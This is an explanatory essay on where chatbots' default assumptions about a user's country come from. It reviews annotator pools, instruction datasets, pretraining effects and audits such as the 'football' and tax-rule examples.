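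Contractors were also generally supposed to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. If a soil technician asked what oven temperature to use before measuring the moisture content of clay, a contractor who knew nothing about soil testing would probably skip the prompt. But if the technician typed only "What temperature should I set the oven to?", the contractor would see nothing technical in it and might assume the question was about baking. The rule removes easily recognised specialist requests but keeps the ones that a general rater is most likely to misread.

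### American raters and American defaults

American raters are a poor explanation for any tendency in InstructGPT to read "football" as American football. Most of the contractors who gave a nationality were not American, and OpenAI warned them against that reading in its guide for the final evaluations. The training data may not have followed the same rule, since OpenAI revised its instructions during the project.

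The explanation also doesn't distinguish a contractor's own habits from her guess about somebody else's. A contractor in Manila might bake in Celsius but write "350°F" because she thinks the customer is American. She could well be right, given that the waitlist began with OpenAI's employees. Her answer would then become a bad default only when the product reached people in other countries, even though her guess about the original customer was correct.

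American defaults could also come from the researchers who screened the contractors and wrote their instructions, or from the pretraining text. InstructGPT's records are not enough to separate these influences. Comparing InstructGPT with a model whose raters came from one country would not be enough either. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), which describes DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, reports that all the participants lived in the United Kingdom and spoke English as their first language. If Sparrow assumed British conventions more often than InstructGPT did, the cause could be the different raters or the different pretrained models.

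Anthropic's early data fit the simple story more closely. The company recruited mainly through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and invited workers in the United States who held the site's "master" qualification. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) explains that Anthropic had tried workers from other countries and found their data considerably worse, based on spot checks rather than a systematic comparison. Roughly 20 workers had produced about 80% of the data by the time Anthropic chose whom to keep working with. It judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were.

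These workers wrote their own messages and then chose the better of two replies, so unlike InstructGPT's contractors, they knew what the writer of the request wanted. If a worker typed "Explain the rules of football" and chose an explanation of touchdowns, the choice reflected what the worker meant. But the workers still differed from users. They were paid annotators in the United States who had to think of something to ask, and a user in Lagos who typed the same words might want the rules of soccer.

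The workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. Researchers may have caused some of this disagreement by misreading messages that the workers understood because they had written them. Anthropic also discarded comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Like OpenAI's rule on skipping, this could remove cases where two readings of a message seemed almost equally good.

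### Who contributed to public instruction datasets

Researchers outside the large companies have built or collected their own data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a project in which more than 13,500 volunteers contributed messages in 35 languages. English was the most common because the project began among English-speaking open-source programmers. Spanish came second after prominent figures in Spanish-language machine learning publicised the project. Only 270 contributors had answered a survey when the dataset came out. Of these, 89.1% were male, and the median age was 26. A small number of very active volunteers also supplied a large part of the data. The contributors were therefore not a cross-section of the people who speak the 35 languages.

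OpenAssistant's volunteers also built conversations one message at a time. One person could write the opening request, another could answer as the assistant, and a third could reply as the user, even changing the original intent. A follow-up may therefore reflect what a later volunteer found interesting, and is weak evidence of whether the assistant had understood the original request.

Deliberate recruitment helps, but only partly. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes how researchers recruited people of varied backgrounds to give feedback. The participants still skewed White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. Another project, Aya, recruited fluent speakers of many languages.

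Other datasets come from people using chatbots. ShareGPT contains conversations that ChatGPT users chose to upload through a browser extension. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) reports that LMSYS-Chat-1M came from a demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models. The dataset includes little information about those visitors. For WildChat, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT on a public web page to anyone who agreed to share the conversation.

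The table compares these collections with InstructGPT and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public release of its comparisons. It also includes two sets of single exchanges: Dolly, which employees of the software company Databricks wrote, and Alpaca, which a language model generated. Most figures for the public datasets other than HH-RLHF come from *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024).

| Dataset | Size | Who wrote the requests | Who answered or rated | Share in English |
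|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | About 12,700 prompts for demonstrations and 33,200 for rankings | Contractors and OpenAI customers | About 40 contractors | At least 96% of prompts |
| HH-RLHF | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | Mostly US-based crowdworkers | The same workers, choosing between model replies | Not reported |
| Dolly | 15,011 exchanges | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | All |
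| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages | Volunteers | Volunteers | 56% of turns |
| Alpaca | 52,002 exchanges | A language model | A language model | All |
| ShareGPT | 94,145 conversations | ChatGPT users who chose to share | ChatGPT | 92% of turns |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1,000,000 conversations | Visitors from about 210,000 internet addresses | 25 language models | 78% of turns |
| WildChat | 1,039,785 conversations | Visitors from about 205,000 internet addresses | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 53% of turns |

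WildChat is the most international of the collections of real requests, but its mix of countries is unusual. The United States accounts for 21.6%, Russia for 15.6%, China for 10.0% and Hong Kong for 4.6%. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in Russia, mainland China or Hong Kong, so WildChat's free page, which required no account, probably attracted people who could not easily use the ordinary product. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) adds that the dataset mainly reflects people comfortable with this kind of technical interface.

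Zhao and colleagues also tested how well one dataset covers another. They trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on the opening requests in each dataset, then used log loss, as in the football example, to measure how well each copy predicted the opening requests in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted OpenAssistant and ShareGPT better than any other copy except the ones trained on those datasets. Real users had evidently asked for much of what the volunteers thought of asking. But the test measures only how predictable the words of a request are. A model could predict "Explain the rules of football" well and still explain a different game from the one the user meant.

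### Instruction data written by models

Many of the answers in these datasets have no human author. Developers trained Vicuna on ShareGPT, which contains questions people asked and answers ChatGPT wrote. Alpaca's developers used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model descended from InstructGPT, to generate the requests as well as the answers. If that model tended to interpret "football" as American football, Alpaca's data could contain the same tendency without any annotator having reconsidered it.

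In the football example, the model trained on annotators' requests gave the American game a probability of 0.913. If developers sampled 1,000 answers from it at that probability, about 913 would explain American football. A new model trained on those answers would learn nearly the same default.

Selecting among generated answers can strengthen a model's default interpretation. Suppose the developers generate two answers each time and have another model choose the better one. If the second model also favors American football, an answer about association football is chosen only when both answers describe that game, which has a probability of 0.087², or less than 1%. The share of answers about American football would then rise from 91% to more than 99%, even though no human annotator's beliefs had changed.

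Developers can also use generated data to weaken a default, for example by telling the model to write requests from people in Nigeria. The result depends on what the model knows about Nigeria and how well the developers worded the instruction. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) argues that synthetic data and model judges shift important decisions away from the people who contribute data and toward the judge model and the people who prompt it. A survey of annotators would reveal little about a dataset made this way. One would need to know which model produced it, what instructions the developers gave, and whose data that model was trained on.

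### What developers now disclose

Little of this information is public for the most widely used systems. Zhao and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies often do not release their most important instruction datasets. OpenAI's 2025 account of how it updates ChatGPT does not give the share of ideal responses that people wrote, or describe those people. The InstructGPT survey covered only 19 people, but developers usually publish even less about the annotators behind a current chatbot.

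The work has also changed. Anthropic found in 2022 that excellent conversations were easier to get on Upwork, where it could pay by the hour, although Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster. Developers now also buy specialist work from companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor, which recruit doctors, lawyers and programmers to write and grade answers.

Specialists can answer requests that a general rater would have to skip, and may notice that a detail is missing. They also bring the conventions of the places where they trained. An American employment lawyer who reads "Can my boss fire me without a reason?" may think of at-will employment, under which American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. Many other countries require a valid one. To predict the default, one would therefore need to know where a developer's lawyers had practised and whether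 the developer had told them to assume a country.

Outsiders also generally cannot find out what proportion of a chatbot's training requests came from users, how raters handled unclear requests, or how many they skipped. The annotators' probabilities in the theoretical account are therefore unknown for current systems.

### How the user population has changed

By mid-2025 ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Its fastest growth was in lower- and middle-income countries, according to a 2025 study by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, cited in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026). This growth means that a default chosen to suit the average user of 2022 could become less suitable each year even if the model never changed. Most users may still live elsewhere, because a small group can grow quickly.

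The mismatch will differ between products. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, found that use was heavily concentrated in high-income countries. An American or European default might therefore suit a larger share of Claude's users than of ChatGPT's, although ovens and unemployment insurance differ even between Germany and the United States.

People's requests have probably changed as well. In the InstructGPT ranking data, contractors classed 45.6% of customers' prompts as text generation and 11.2% as brainstorming. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's sample of ChatGPT conversations from four countries, practical guidance was the largest category at 28.8%, followed by seeking information at 22.0% and writing at 21.5%. The categories do not match exactly, so the size of the change is uncertain. But requests for guidance are more likely than requests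 for stories to depend on local law, prices or medical services, so wrong assumptions about the user's country can matter more often.

An earlier study, *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), compared real requests, in 94,145 samples from ShareGPT, with 2,911 datasets used in language research. (Its first author, Siru Ouyang, is not the Ouyang who led the InstructGPT study.) Question answering and text classification made up more than two-thirds of the research datasets, whereas almost all the ShareGPT requests asked for free-form writing. Over 80% of the research datasets drew on Wikipedia or news. These differences help explain why OpenAI's contractors preferred InstructGPT to models trained on FLAN and T0, two compilations of research tasks.

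*The Shifted and The Overlooked* also found that people who asked for an analysis usually did not say which aspects to cover. One user wanted help analysing Robert Frost's poem "The Road Not Taken" and only later asked about its metaphors. A typical research task, by contrast, might limit the answers to a fixed list of 25 kinds of financial risk. A model trained on such tasks would get little practice working out what a person had left unsaid. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, since developers have trained on conversational data for years.

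### Users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan

Platform reports can cover hundreds of millions of people, but outsiders cannot examine the conversations they are based on. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories. The data include 202,590 conversations held between December 2022 and February 2026, and each person's age and gender.

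Most conversations in every country were for personal use, from 55.0% in Nigeria to 63.7% in Brazil. Across the whole sample, 20.8% were for work and 19.6% for coursework. In the study by Chatterji and colleagues, work accounted for 27% of use worldwide, compared with 18.5% in the Indian part of this sample. The Indian participants were young and many were students, so the gap may reflect who was sampled more than how people in India use these systems.

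Roy Chowdhury and Garimella classified the conversations using OpenAI's 24 categories, then separately grouped similar conversations within each country without a fixed list. Translation between Urdu and English was the largest group in Pakistan, at 7.2%. Current affairs was the second-largest group in Nigeria, at 7.0%. Ways of earning money online accounted for 5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan. Religious questions were prominent in Nigeria and Pakistan but were not among the top 15 groups in India or Brazil.

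The study concludes that OpenAI's categories conceal these local uses. This is more convincing for religious questions and online earning, which can disappear into broad headings such as practical guidance, than for translation and health, which the categories include. Measured by those categories, too, Pakistan led in translation and Brazil in health and self-care.

A heading like that also doesn't show what a good answer requires. "When does the fast end today?" might come from a Muslim in Karachi during Ramadan or a Christian in Lagos during a church fast. Answering the first person requires the local time of sunset, and answering the second requires the rule of a particular church. Both questions might count as seeking information, so two countries could have identical totals in that category and still need different defaults.

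Many users did supply context. For each country, one of the researchers read 100 conversations in which a classifier had detected users expressing feelings or reflections. The researcher found that nearly all also contained a request. One person described a long-distance relationship at length, then asked whether the age gap was acceptable in India. Naming the country gives the model a strong cue, and the story narrows down what kind of advice would help.

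This way of using ChatGPT appears to have grown. Among 449 people with long histories, the share of expressive conversations rose by 13.7 percentage points between their first three active months and their last three. The share itself is uncertain, because the researchers checked the classifier by hand and found that only 35% of the conversations it labelled expressive belonged in that category. People may have learned to give more context, or newer models may have encouraged them to. In either case, a default matters less when the user has explained the situation than in a one-line request.

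In India, 88.6% of conversations that asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, compared with 68.7% of expressive ones. Most of that difference came from the topics, since people discussing the same topic usually used English about as often in both kinds of conversation. An instruction dataset that collected only English requests from India would still cover tasks better than personal matters. The percentages are rough because the language detector often misidentifies Hindi and Urdu written in Roman letters.

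The participants were not a representative sample of any country. Two-thirds were men, and the median age ranged from 24 in Pakistan to 32 in Brazil. All came through Clickworker, a site where people do small online tasks for money, which probably inflated the share of conversations about online earning. Doing this kind of work also makes them unusually similar to the people who produce instruction data. A farmer or shopkeeper who had never done online work might differ from annotators more than these participants did. The sample included no one who uses AI only through WhatsApp or a search engine.

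Heavy users also had more influence on the results. Participants donated a mean of about 162 conversations each, but the median was 60. A figure such as 7.2% for Urdu translation is therefore a share of conversations, and the share of people who use ChatGPT for translation could be quite different.

How researchers obtain conversations can considerably change what they find about usage. In *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026) classified most of 37,845 WildChat conversations from Australia as work-related. Australians may use ChatGPT for work more than people in the other four countries do, but visitors to a free research page also differ from people who donate their everyday account history. The two studies cannot separate these explanations.

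### What a log leaves out

Suppose a log ends after a user asks "What temperature should I set the oven to?" and the model answers "350°F". The user may have baked a good cake, or she may have seen that her dial only went up to 250°C and looked up the answer elsewhere. The log would be the same in both cases, and it doesn't record whether she was baking at all.

A follow-up such as "I meant Celsius" would be good evidence of a misunderstanding, but only about 41% of the conversations in WildChat went beyond a single exchange. Longer conversations can also be hard to interpret. A user who adds "for a pizza" may be correcting the model's assumption that the question was about a cake, or may have finished the cake and be asking about a different dish.

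Classifying the conversations does not solve this problem, because someone still has to guess what the user meant. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a model for most of the labelling, then had one of the researchers label 194 conversations without seeing the model's labels. The model and the researcher agreed 88% of the time on whether a conversation concerned work, coursework or personal matters. That is reassuring for such broad categories, but neither could ask the users what they had meant. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella acknowledge a similar limit, noting that they could see people asking about health but not whether the answers were accurate or helpful.

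## Training experiments that change the annotators or their data

Suppose a chatbot explains touchdowns to a user in Lagos who asked about football. The mistake might come from the annotators, their instructions, or web pages in the pretraining text. To isolate the annotators' effect, researchers could ask one team in Ohio and another in Lagos to answer the same prompts under the same instructions, then train a copy of one pretrained model on each team's answers. If the copies explained different games, the difference between the teams would be the cause. Real experiments rarely change only the annotators, because new annotators often come with different tasks, instructions or amounts of data.

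### Models that depend on particular annotators

This concern predates chatbots. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets that crowdworkers had written to train and test language models. A few workers wrote most of the examples. In OpenBookQA, a collection of multiple-choice science questions, 84 people wrote 5,457 examples, and one person wrote 24% of them.

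The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from Google, and tested it on questions by five annotators whose questions were not in the training data. For comparison, they split the same data at random, so that one person's questions could appear in both training and testing. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on unseen annotators was 12 to 23 points lower than on the random split for all five groups they tried. Results on the other datasets were mixed, ranging from 9.5 points lower to 6.5 higher on CommonsenseQA, and from 4.6 lower to 2.5 higher on MNLI, which is much larger.

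Some annotators may write harder questions. To check, the researchers held out one prolific annotator at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data while keeping the training set the same size. Accuracy quickly rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA but barely changed on MNLI. The rise on the first two datasets is hard to explain if the questions were just difficult.

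BERT had evidently learned something about individual writers, but probably not how they interpret requests. The task in a multiple-choice question is explicit, and in OpenBookQA the same worker wrote the question and its wrong options, so nobody had to guess what a stranger meant. BERT may instead have learned how each worker makes up wrong answers.

### Patterns that come from the task instructions

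Annotators also copy the examples that researchers give them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets and the instructions crowdworkers had received. On average, 73% of the sample questions in a dataset's instructions followed a single word pattern, and so did about 60% of the questions crowdworkers then wrote. In DROP, which tests reasoning about numbers in a passage, 70% of the sample questions and 62.5% of the crowdworkers' questions asked "How many" of something from a short list that included yards, points and touchdowns. Many of DROP's passages describe American football games, so the samples were not the only influence.

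A small experiment by Parmar and colleagues strengthens the causal claim. Ten graduate students wrote questions for two of the tasks, with and without samples in the instructions. With samples, 68% of the questions about event duration used the phrase "how long", compared with 38% without. In the other task, the share of questions that asked for a name was 32% with samples and 8% without.

These patterns can limit what a model learns. A model trained only on DROP questions that fit the pattern scored 75.7 on similar questions and 31.8 on the rest. Training on the full dataset raised the score on the rest to 78.9, so those questions were not inherently harder. On the six datasets where Parmar and colleagues tested two sizes of a model called T5, the smaller version's average score was 16% lower on questions outside the pattern, while the larger version's was only 8% lower. Today's models are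 far larger still and may be less sensitive to such patterns.

If the Ohio and Lagos teams both received sample answers about touchdowns, they might write similar data, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that a team's location makes no difference. Instructions can also discourage American assumptions, as when OpenAI warned its contractors not to take "football" to mean the American game.

### InstructGPT's two tests

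Ouyang and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3 on about a million examples of research tasks from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Contractors compared these models' answers with those of a baseline, GPT-3 trained on the contractors' own demonstrations. Against this baseline, the FLAN model won 29.8% of comparisons, the T0 model won 26.8%, and InstructGPT won 73.4%.

InstructGPT's score is hard to compare with those of the FLAN and T0 models because it had also gone through reinforcement learning. The baseline had not, so it differed from the FLAN and T0 models mainly in its data. Contractors preferred the outputs of the baseline, trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, to those of the models trained on a million research examples, even though OpenAI had selected the FLAN and T0 versions that its reward model scored highest.

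The instruction data clearly affected how useful people found the answers. But FLAN and T0 differ from the demonstrations in their tasks as well as in who wrote them. Ouyang and colleagues point out that classification and question answering, which are common in research datasets, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. A model trained mostly to choose labels might write a poor story even if it interpreted the request correctly. The judges also came from the workforce that had produced OpenAI's data, so they may have favoured answers written in the style they had been taught.

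OpenAI's test of its reward models changed the people but not the tasks. The models were only 2.8 points less accurate for contractors left out of training. This is weak evidence that it hardly matters who rates the answers, because the left-out contractors had passed the same screening test and worked on the same project as the others. Even the separate group that OpenAI hired without screening came through the same vendors, and none of these contractors represented users in another country.

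Raters from another country might not have lowered the overall accuracy by much either. Suppose a new group of raters agrees with the old one on 95% of comparisons and has the opposite preference on the other 5%, all of which depend on an assumption about the user's country. A reward model that predicts the old group's preferences correctly 72.4% of the time, as OpenAI's did, would be right about the new group's only 27.6% of the time on that 5%. Its overall accuracy would fall by about 2.2 points (5% of the 44.8-point difference), which is less than the gap OpenAI found between groups of its own contractors.

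### Guessing a speaker's word

A more direct test of understanding requires cases where the speaker's intent is known. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without saying certain related words, and another tries to guess it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. In one American game, the hints described a company owner whose phones have a bitten fruit as their symbol, and the answer was Steve Jobs. Each transcript stopped just before the correct guess, and the model had to supply the word. The researchers used only games the players had won, so at least one listener had understood the hints.

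They gave the transcripts to pretrained models and to versions of them that developers had tuned on instruction data. Before tuning, accuracy was similar across the three dialects, at about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, a French company's open model. Tuning raised Mistral's accuracy in all three, but much more for American speakers. The table shows the gains for two tuned versions of Mistral and for Yi, a Chinese company's model.

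| Pretrained model and tuned version | Indian English | Nigerian English | American English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B to Mistral SFT | +15.2 points | +20.3 points | +29.3 points |
| Mistral 7B to OpenChat 3.5 | +20.3 points | +27.9 points | +36.3 points |
| Yi-6B to Yi-6B-Chat | +7.4 points | +2.4 points | +4.0 points |

The largest gap between dialects grew from about 1 point before tuning to 17.1 points after. Nearly all the change in the Mistral models came from training on demonstrations. Later training on preferences between answers made little difference, though it significantly improved one model's accuracy for American speakers.

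This is a shift in wording, since the players wanted the same kind of thing from their partners but described their words differently. It suggests a tuned model may be better at working out what an American means than what an Indian or Nigerian means. But the players in each country also had different conversations, and some hints may have been harder than others for any outsider. Yi's largest gain was in Indian English, so tuning does not always help American speakers most.

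The study also can't show that American annotators caused the gap, because Ryan and colleagues tested models that others had already trained and did not vary the annotators. A language model generated the conversations used to tune Mistral SFT, and the later preference training for both Mistral models relied on GPT-4's judgements, so any human influence on those judgements was indirect.

### What a weak score before tuning can hide

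A model that gets 8% of the words right may be capable of more than its score suggests, because pretrained models often fail to follow a task's format. Tuning may just let them use what they learned in pretraining. Suppose a model could work out 44% of the words from American hints and 28% from Indian hints, but before tuning it follows the game's format only one time in five. It would score about 9% and 6%. If tuning taught it to follow the format every time, the gap would grow from 3 points to 16 without the model learning anything about either dialect.

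Those figures resemble the OpenChat result, although the measured gap before tuning was even smaller. This effect might account for much of the growth in the gap, but probably not all of it. Format can also matter a lot, as it did for Qwen, another Chinese model. Its chat version at first did worse than the pretrained one because it began with an explanation and reached the length limit before giving its guess. When Ryan and colleagues allowed a longer answer and used the format intended for Qwen, the chat version improved and did best on American English.

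More broadly, pretraining may supply a model's defaults, and tuning may only select among them. The web contains a great deal of American English, and many of its pages about football, ovens or employment law assume an American reader. Annotators could then teach a model to answer questions directly, and the model would interpret those questions using what it learned from such pages. An American default would become visible only after tuning, even if no annotator had ever written about football.

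Some evidence supports this division of labour. InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions in languages that were very rare in its instruction data, so it must have relied on pretraining to understand them. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) looked for a similar pattern inside several open models. It found that the pretrained versions almost never followed biasing cues in a prompt, such as the user's own opinion, but already contained a weak trace of the relevant internal signal. Tuning made that signal three to five times stronger and also reoriented it.

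### Swapping the instruction data

To test whether a default comes from the instruction data or from pretraining, researchers can train different pretrained models on the same instruction data, and the same pretrained model on different instruction data. A default that comes from the instruction data should change when that data changes, while one that comes from pretraining should persist until the pretrained model is swapped.

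In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) trained each of two open models, OLMo and T5, separately on Tulu-2, a set of conversations, and on a sample of FLAN, repeating every combination three times to allow for chance. They measured 32 cognitive biases, such as the tendency to prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. On one measure of the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before tuning and −0.32 after its original tuning, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50.

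When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction datasets, most of the OLMo models kept a negative score and most of the T5 models kept a positive one. The direction of the bias therefore came mainly from the pretrained model, even though neither pretrained model showed much bias before tuning. A researcher who saw only the scores from before the swap would probably have blamed the instruction data. The dialect gap could also come mainly from the pretrained model.

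Across all 32 biases, models with the same pretraining resembled each other more than models with the same instruction data did. A standard measure of how well a grouping fits, which runs from −1 to 1, gave 0.104 for grouping by pretraining, 0.028 for grouping by instruction data and 0.014 for random groups, so even the best fit was loose. In a more detailed analysis of individual scenarios, the instruction data had a smaller but statistically significant effect.

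The experiment may understate how much instruction data can affect a model, because Itzhak and colleagues trained only a limited set of added parameters and cut FLAN from 15 million examples to 350,000. They found the same pattern, though, in fully trained versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had released. A more serious limitation is that the experiment tested cognitive biases rather than how models interpret requests. A model's susceptibility to framing could come from pretraining even if its interpretation of "football" came from annotators.

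### Where instruction data does change the result

Ryan and colleagues' language tests suggest the opposite. OpenChat and Mistral SFT both started from the same pretrained model, Mistral. OpenChat's instruction data overlapped with a collection that was 13.1% non-English, while Mistral SFT's data was 99.9% English. The researchers asked the final chat models built on each to find answers in passages written in nine languages. The model built on OpenChat did better than Mistral in most of the languages, while the one built on Mistral SFT did significantly worse than Mistral in six. Pretraining can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both.

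The two training recipes differed in other ways, but the details are consistent with the data having an effect. Bengali results fell in all four chat models the researchers tested. The collection they could examine most closely had only 71 examples in Bengali. Much of the non-English material came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, rather than from annotators recruited for those languages.

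Ryan and colleagues also found a case in which tuning had almost no effect. They tested a reward model for Starling, the chat model built on OpenChat, on 554 questions from Reddit such as "Which country has the best flag?" The reward model's ranking of 21 countries closely matched Americans' opinions in a 2017 Gallup poll, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But the chat model trained with it did not adopt that ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of the original Mistral model. Ryan and colleagues suggest that such questions had not come up in the preference training, so the reward model could not influence the answers.

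These results suggest that instruction data has the most effect on behaviour it demonstrates often. Every example shows a model whether to answer or ask, how long to write and whether to offer one answer or several. Very few show what "football" means, and perhaps none show how to calculate notice periods under Nigerian law. Annotators may therefore have a strong influence on whether a model assumes a country without asking, and a weaker one on which country it assumes. This is an inference from experiments on other behaviour, and a developer that trained a model on thousands of legal questions answered by American lawyers could easily get a different result.

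### Tuning and questions that omit the country

In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) tested both habits at once. They asked questions such as "What is the emergency phone number?" in 12 languages without naming a country. As part of a wider audit, they compared about a dozen open pretrained models with their tuned versions. Each prompt began with three solved questions whose answers don't vary by country, such as arithmetic problems, so that the pretrained models would follow the format.

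Each model's score was how often its answers in languages other than English included the correct answer for the United States, minus how often that answer would also be right in the countries where the language is spoken. In every model family, the tuned versions scored higher than the untuned ones. Larger models also scored higher than smaller ones, before and after tuning, so tuning was not the only source of the American answers.

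A model can score higher without misunderstanding the user. Tuned models listed more answers per question, and the models whose lists grew most also had the largest rise in American answers, with a correlation of 0.95. A longer list has more chances to include any particular country. For example, a pretrained model might answer a German question about oven temperature with "180°C", and the tuned version with "180°C (350°F)". The second answer would count as more American by this measure, though it would serve a German cook just as well.

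Mor-Lan and colleagues suggest that training for helpfulness encourages models to cover several possibilities, and that the models then tend to add the United States as the extra one. If so, the instruction data may have taught the models to list several countries, while pretraining made the United States the one they were most likely to add. An equally possible explanation is that the sample answers in the instruction data often mentioned the United States. Comparing models before and after tuning cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers could distinguish them by training two copies of the same pretrained model, one on lists that mention Nigeria and the other on lists that mention the United States.

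In the same comparison, tuning made models somewhat less likely to favour one country over others that share its language, such as Spain over Honduras. The link between this change and the longer lists was weaker and not statistically significant.

Tuning also pushes different models in different directions. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined cases where a person's own preference conflicts with a cultural norm. Tuning made Llama considerably more likely to follow the preference, while DeepSeek and Mistral became more likely to follow the norm. The developers' data or methods evidently matter, although the model families also differed in pretraining.

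### Pretraining text that comes from tuned models

All of these comparisons assume that annotators have not yet influenced the pretrained model. That was roughly true of GPT-3 but is less true of newer models. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* notes that Qwen's developers used earlier, tuned Qwen models to filter Qwen2.5's pretraining data and write some of it. Ordinary web pages now also contain chatbot answers.

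An annotator's guess about football could therefore reach a new model before its instruction tuning begins. The annotator influences one chatbot, people post its answers online, and the next model learns from them in pretraining. If researchers swapped the new model's instruction data and found that its default stayed the same, they would correctly trace the default to pretraining, but annotators could still have influenced it through the earlier chatbot.

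## Audits of what models assume about a user's country and culture

Researchers can measure which country a model assumes by default without knowing whether the assumption came from annotators or from web pages. They ask a question whose answer depends on the user's country, without naming the country, and record which one the model assumes. They then ask again, stating the country or hinting at it, to see whether the model answers differently with better evidence.

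The mistake also happens outside tests. Wang and Suresh cite a business magazine's report that accountants in Canada spent part of the 2026 tax season correcting AI-generated advice based on American tax rules. Such reports can't show how common the mistake is, because nobody counted how often the same systems answered for the right country.

### Which country's rules

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Tax filing and payment procedures" and "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They removed the names of countries, laws and agencies, and a bilingual researcher produced each prompt in English and Chinese. Wang and Suresh tested four models from American developers (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese developers (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B).

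Each model answered every prompt under three system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. One added no instruction, another told the model to be helpful, direct and concise, and the third told it to give only its "single best response". A bilingual annotator labelled all 2,520 responses without knowing which model had written them. For example, a response about the IRS, the American tax agency, counted as American, and one that said most countries tax higher incomes at higher rates counted as general.

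The study reports its results separately for American and Chinese developers. The table combines them, giving each of the seven models equal weight.

| Instruction | Language | United States | China | Another country | Several countries | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | English | 23.6% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 46.2% | 25.5% |
| None added | Chinese | 1.0% | 51.0% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
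| Be helpful | English | 25.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 28.1% | 45.2% |
| Be helpful | Chinese | 1.4% | 45.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 43.6% |
| Give one answer | English | 74.5% | 0.7% | 16.0% | 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Give one answer | Chinese | 2.4% | 53.3% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 42.9% |

When the models had to give one answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts assumed the United States, three times the share without that requirement. The additional American answers mostly replaced responses that compared several countries. In Chinese, 53.3% of responses assumed China, compared with 51.0% without the requirement. In ordinary use, therefore, a person who writes in Chinese often gets an answer based only on China's rules, while a person who writes in English more often gets a comparison or a general explanation.

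The effect was in the same direction for all seven models under all three instructions, but its size is less certain because there were so few models. For the American developers' models with no added instruction, switching from English to Chinese raised the share of China-based answers by 42.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 17.1 to 65.0. Models also differed a good deal in how often they assumed the United States. Across the three instructions, GPT-5.4 did so in 25.0% of its English responses and Gemini 3 Flash in 53.9%.

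A developer's country doesn't explain the pattern. When they had to give one answer in English, the Chinese developers' models assumed the United States 81.1% of the time, compared with 69.6% for the American developers' models. The cause could again be pretraining text or instruction data, or it could be hidden instructions that companies can add to models they serve over the internet. Wang and Suresh don't say which is responsible.

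### What the single-answer result measures

The figure of 74.5% shows how often the United States was the models' most likely answer for an English-speaking user, not how much probability they gave it. The models ran at a setting that makes them give their most likely answer almost every time, so a model that gave the United States a probability of 30%, and every other country less, would answer with the United States on nearly every prompt. In the same way, training can turn a modest majority among raters into a fixed habit in the model.

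It is also not obvious that models are wrong to assume the user is in China. The Chinese prompts used simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, so the script was evidence of where the user lived. Some of the wording was evidence too, such as the Chinese for "administrative reconsideration" in one prompt, which is the name of a particular appeal procedure in mainland law. The Chinese prompts may therefore have contained stronger cues to the user's country than the English ones, despite efforts to remove them, and this could account for some of the difference between the languages.

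How well a user's language predicts their country depends on who uses the product. Most people who write simplified Chinese live in mainland China, but OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT there, so emigrants and students abroad are probably overrepresented among people who ask it about pensions in Chinese. A nurse in Toronto who asks about overtime in Chinese needs Ontario's rules. An answer based on Chinese labour law would be fluent but useless to her, and she might not know enough about Canadian law to notice.

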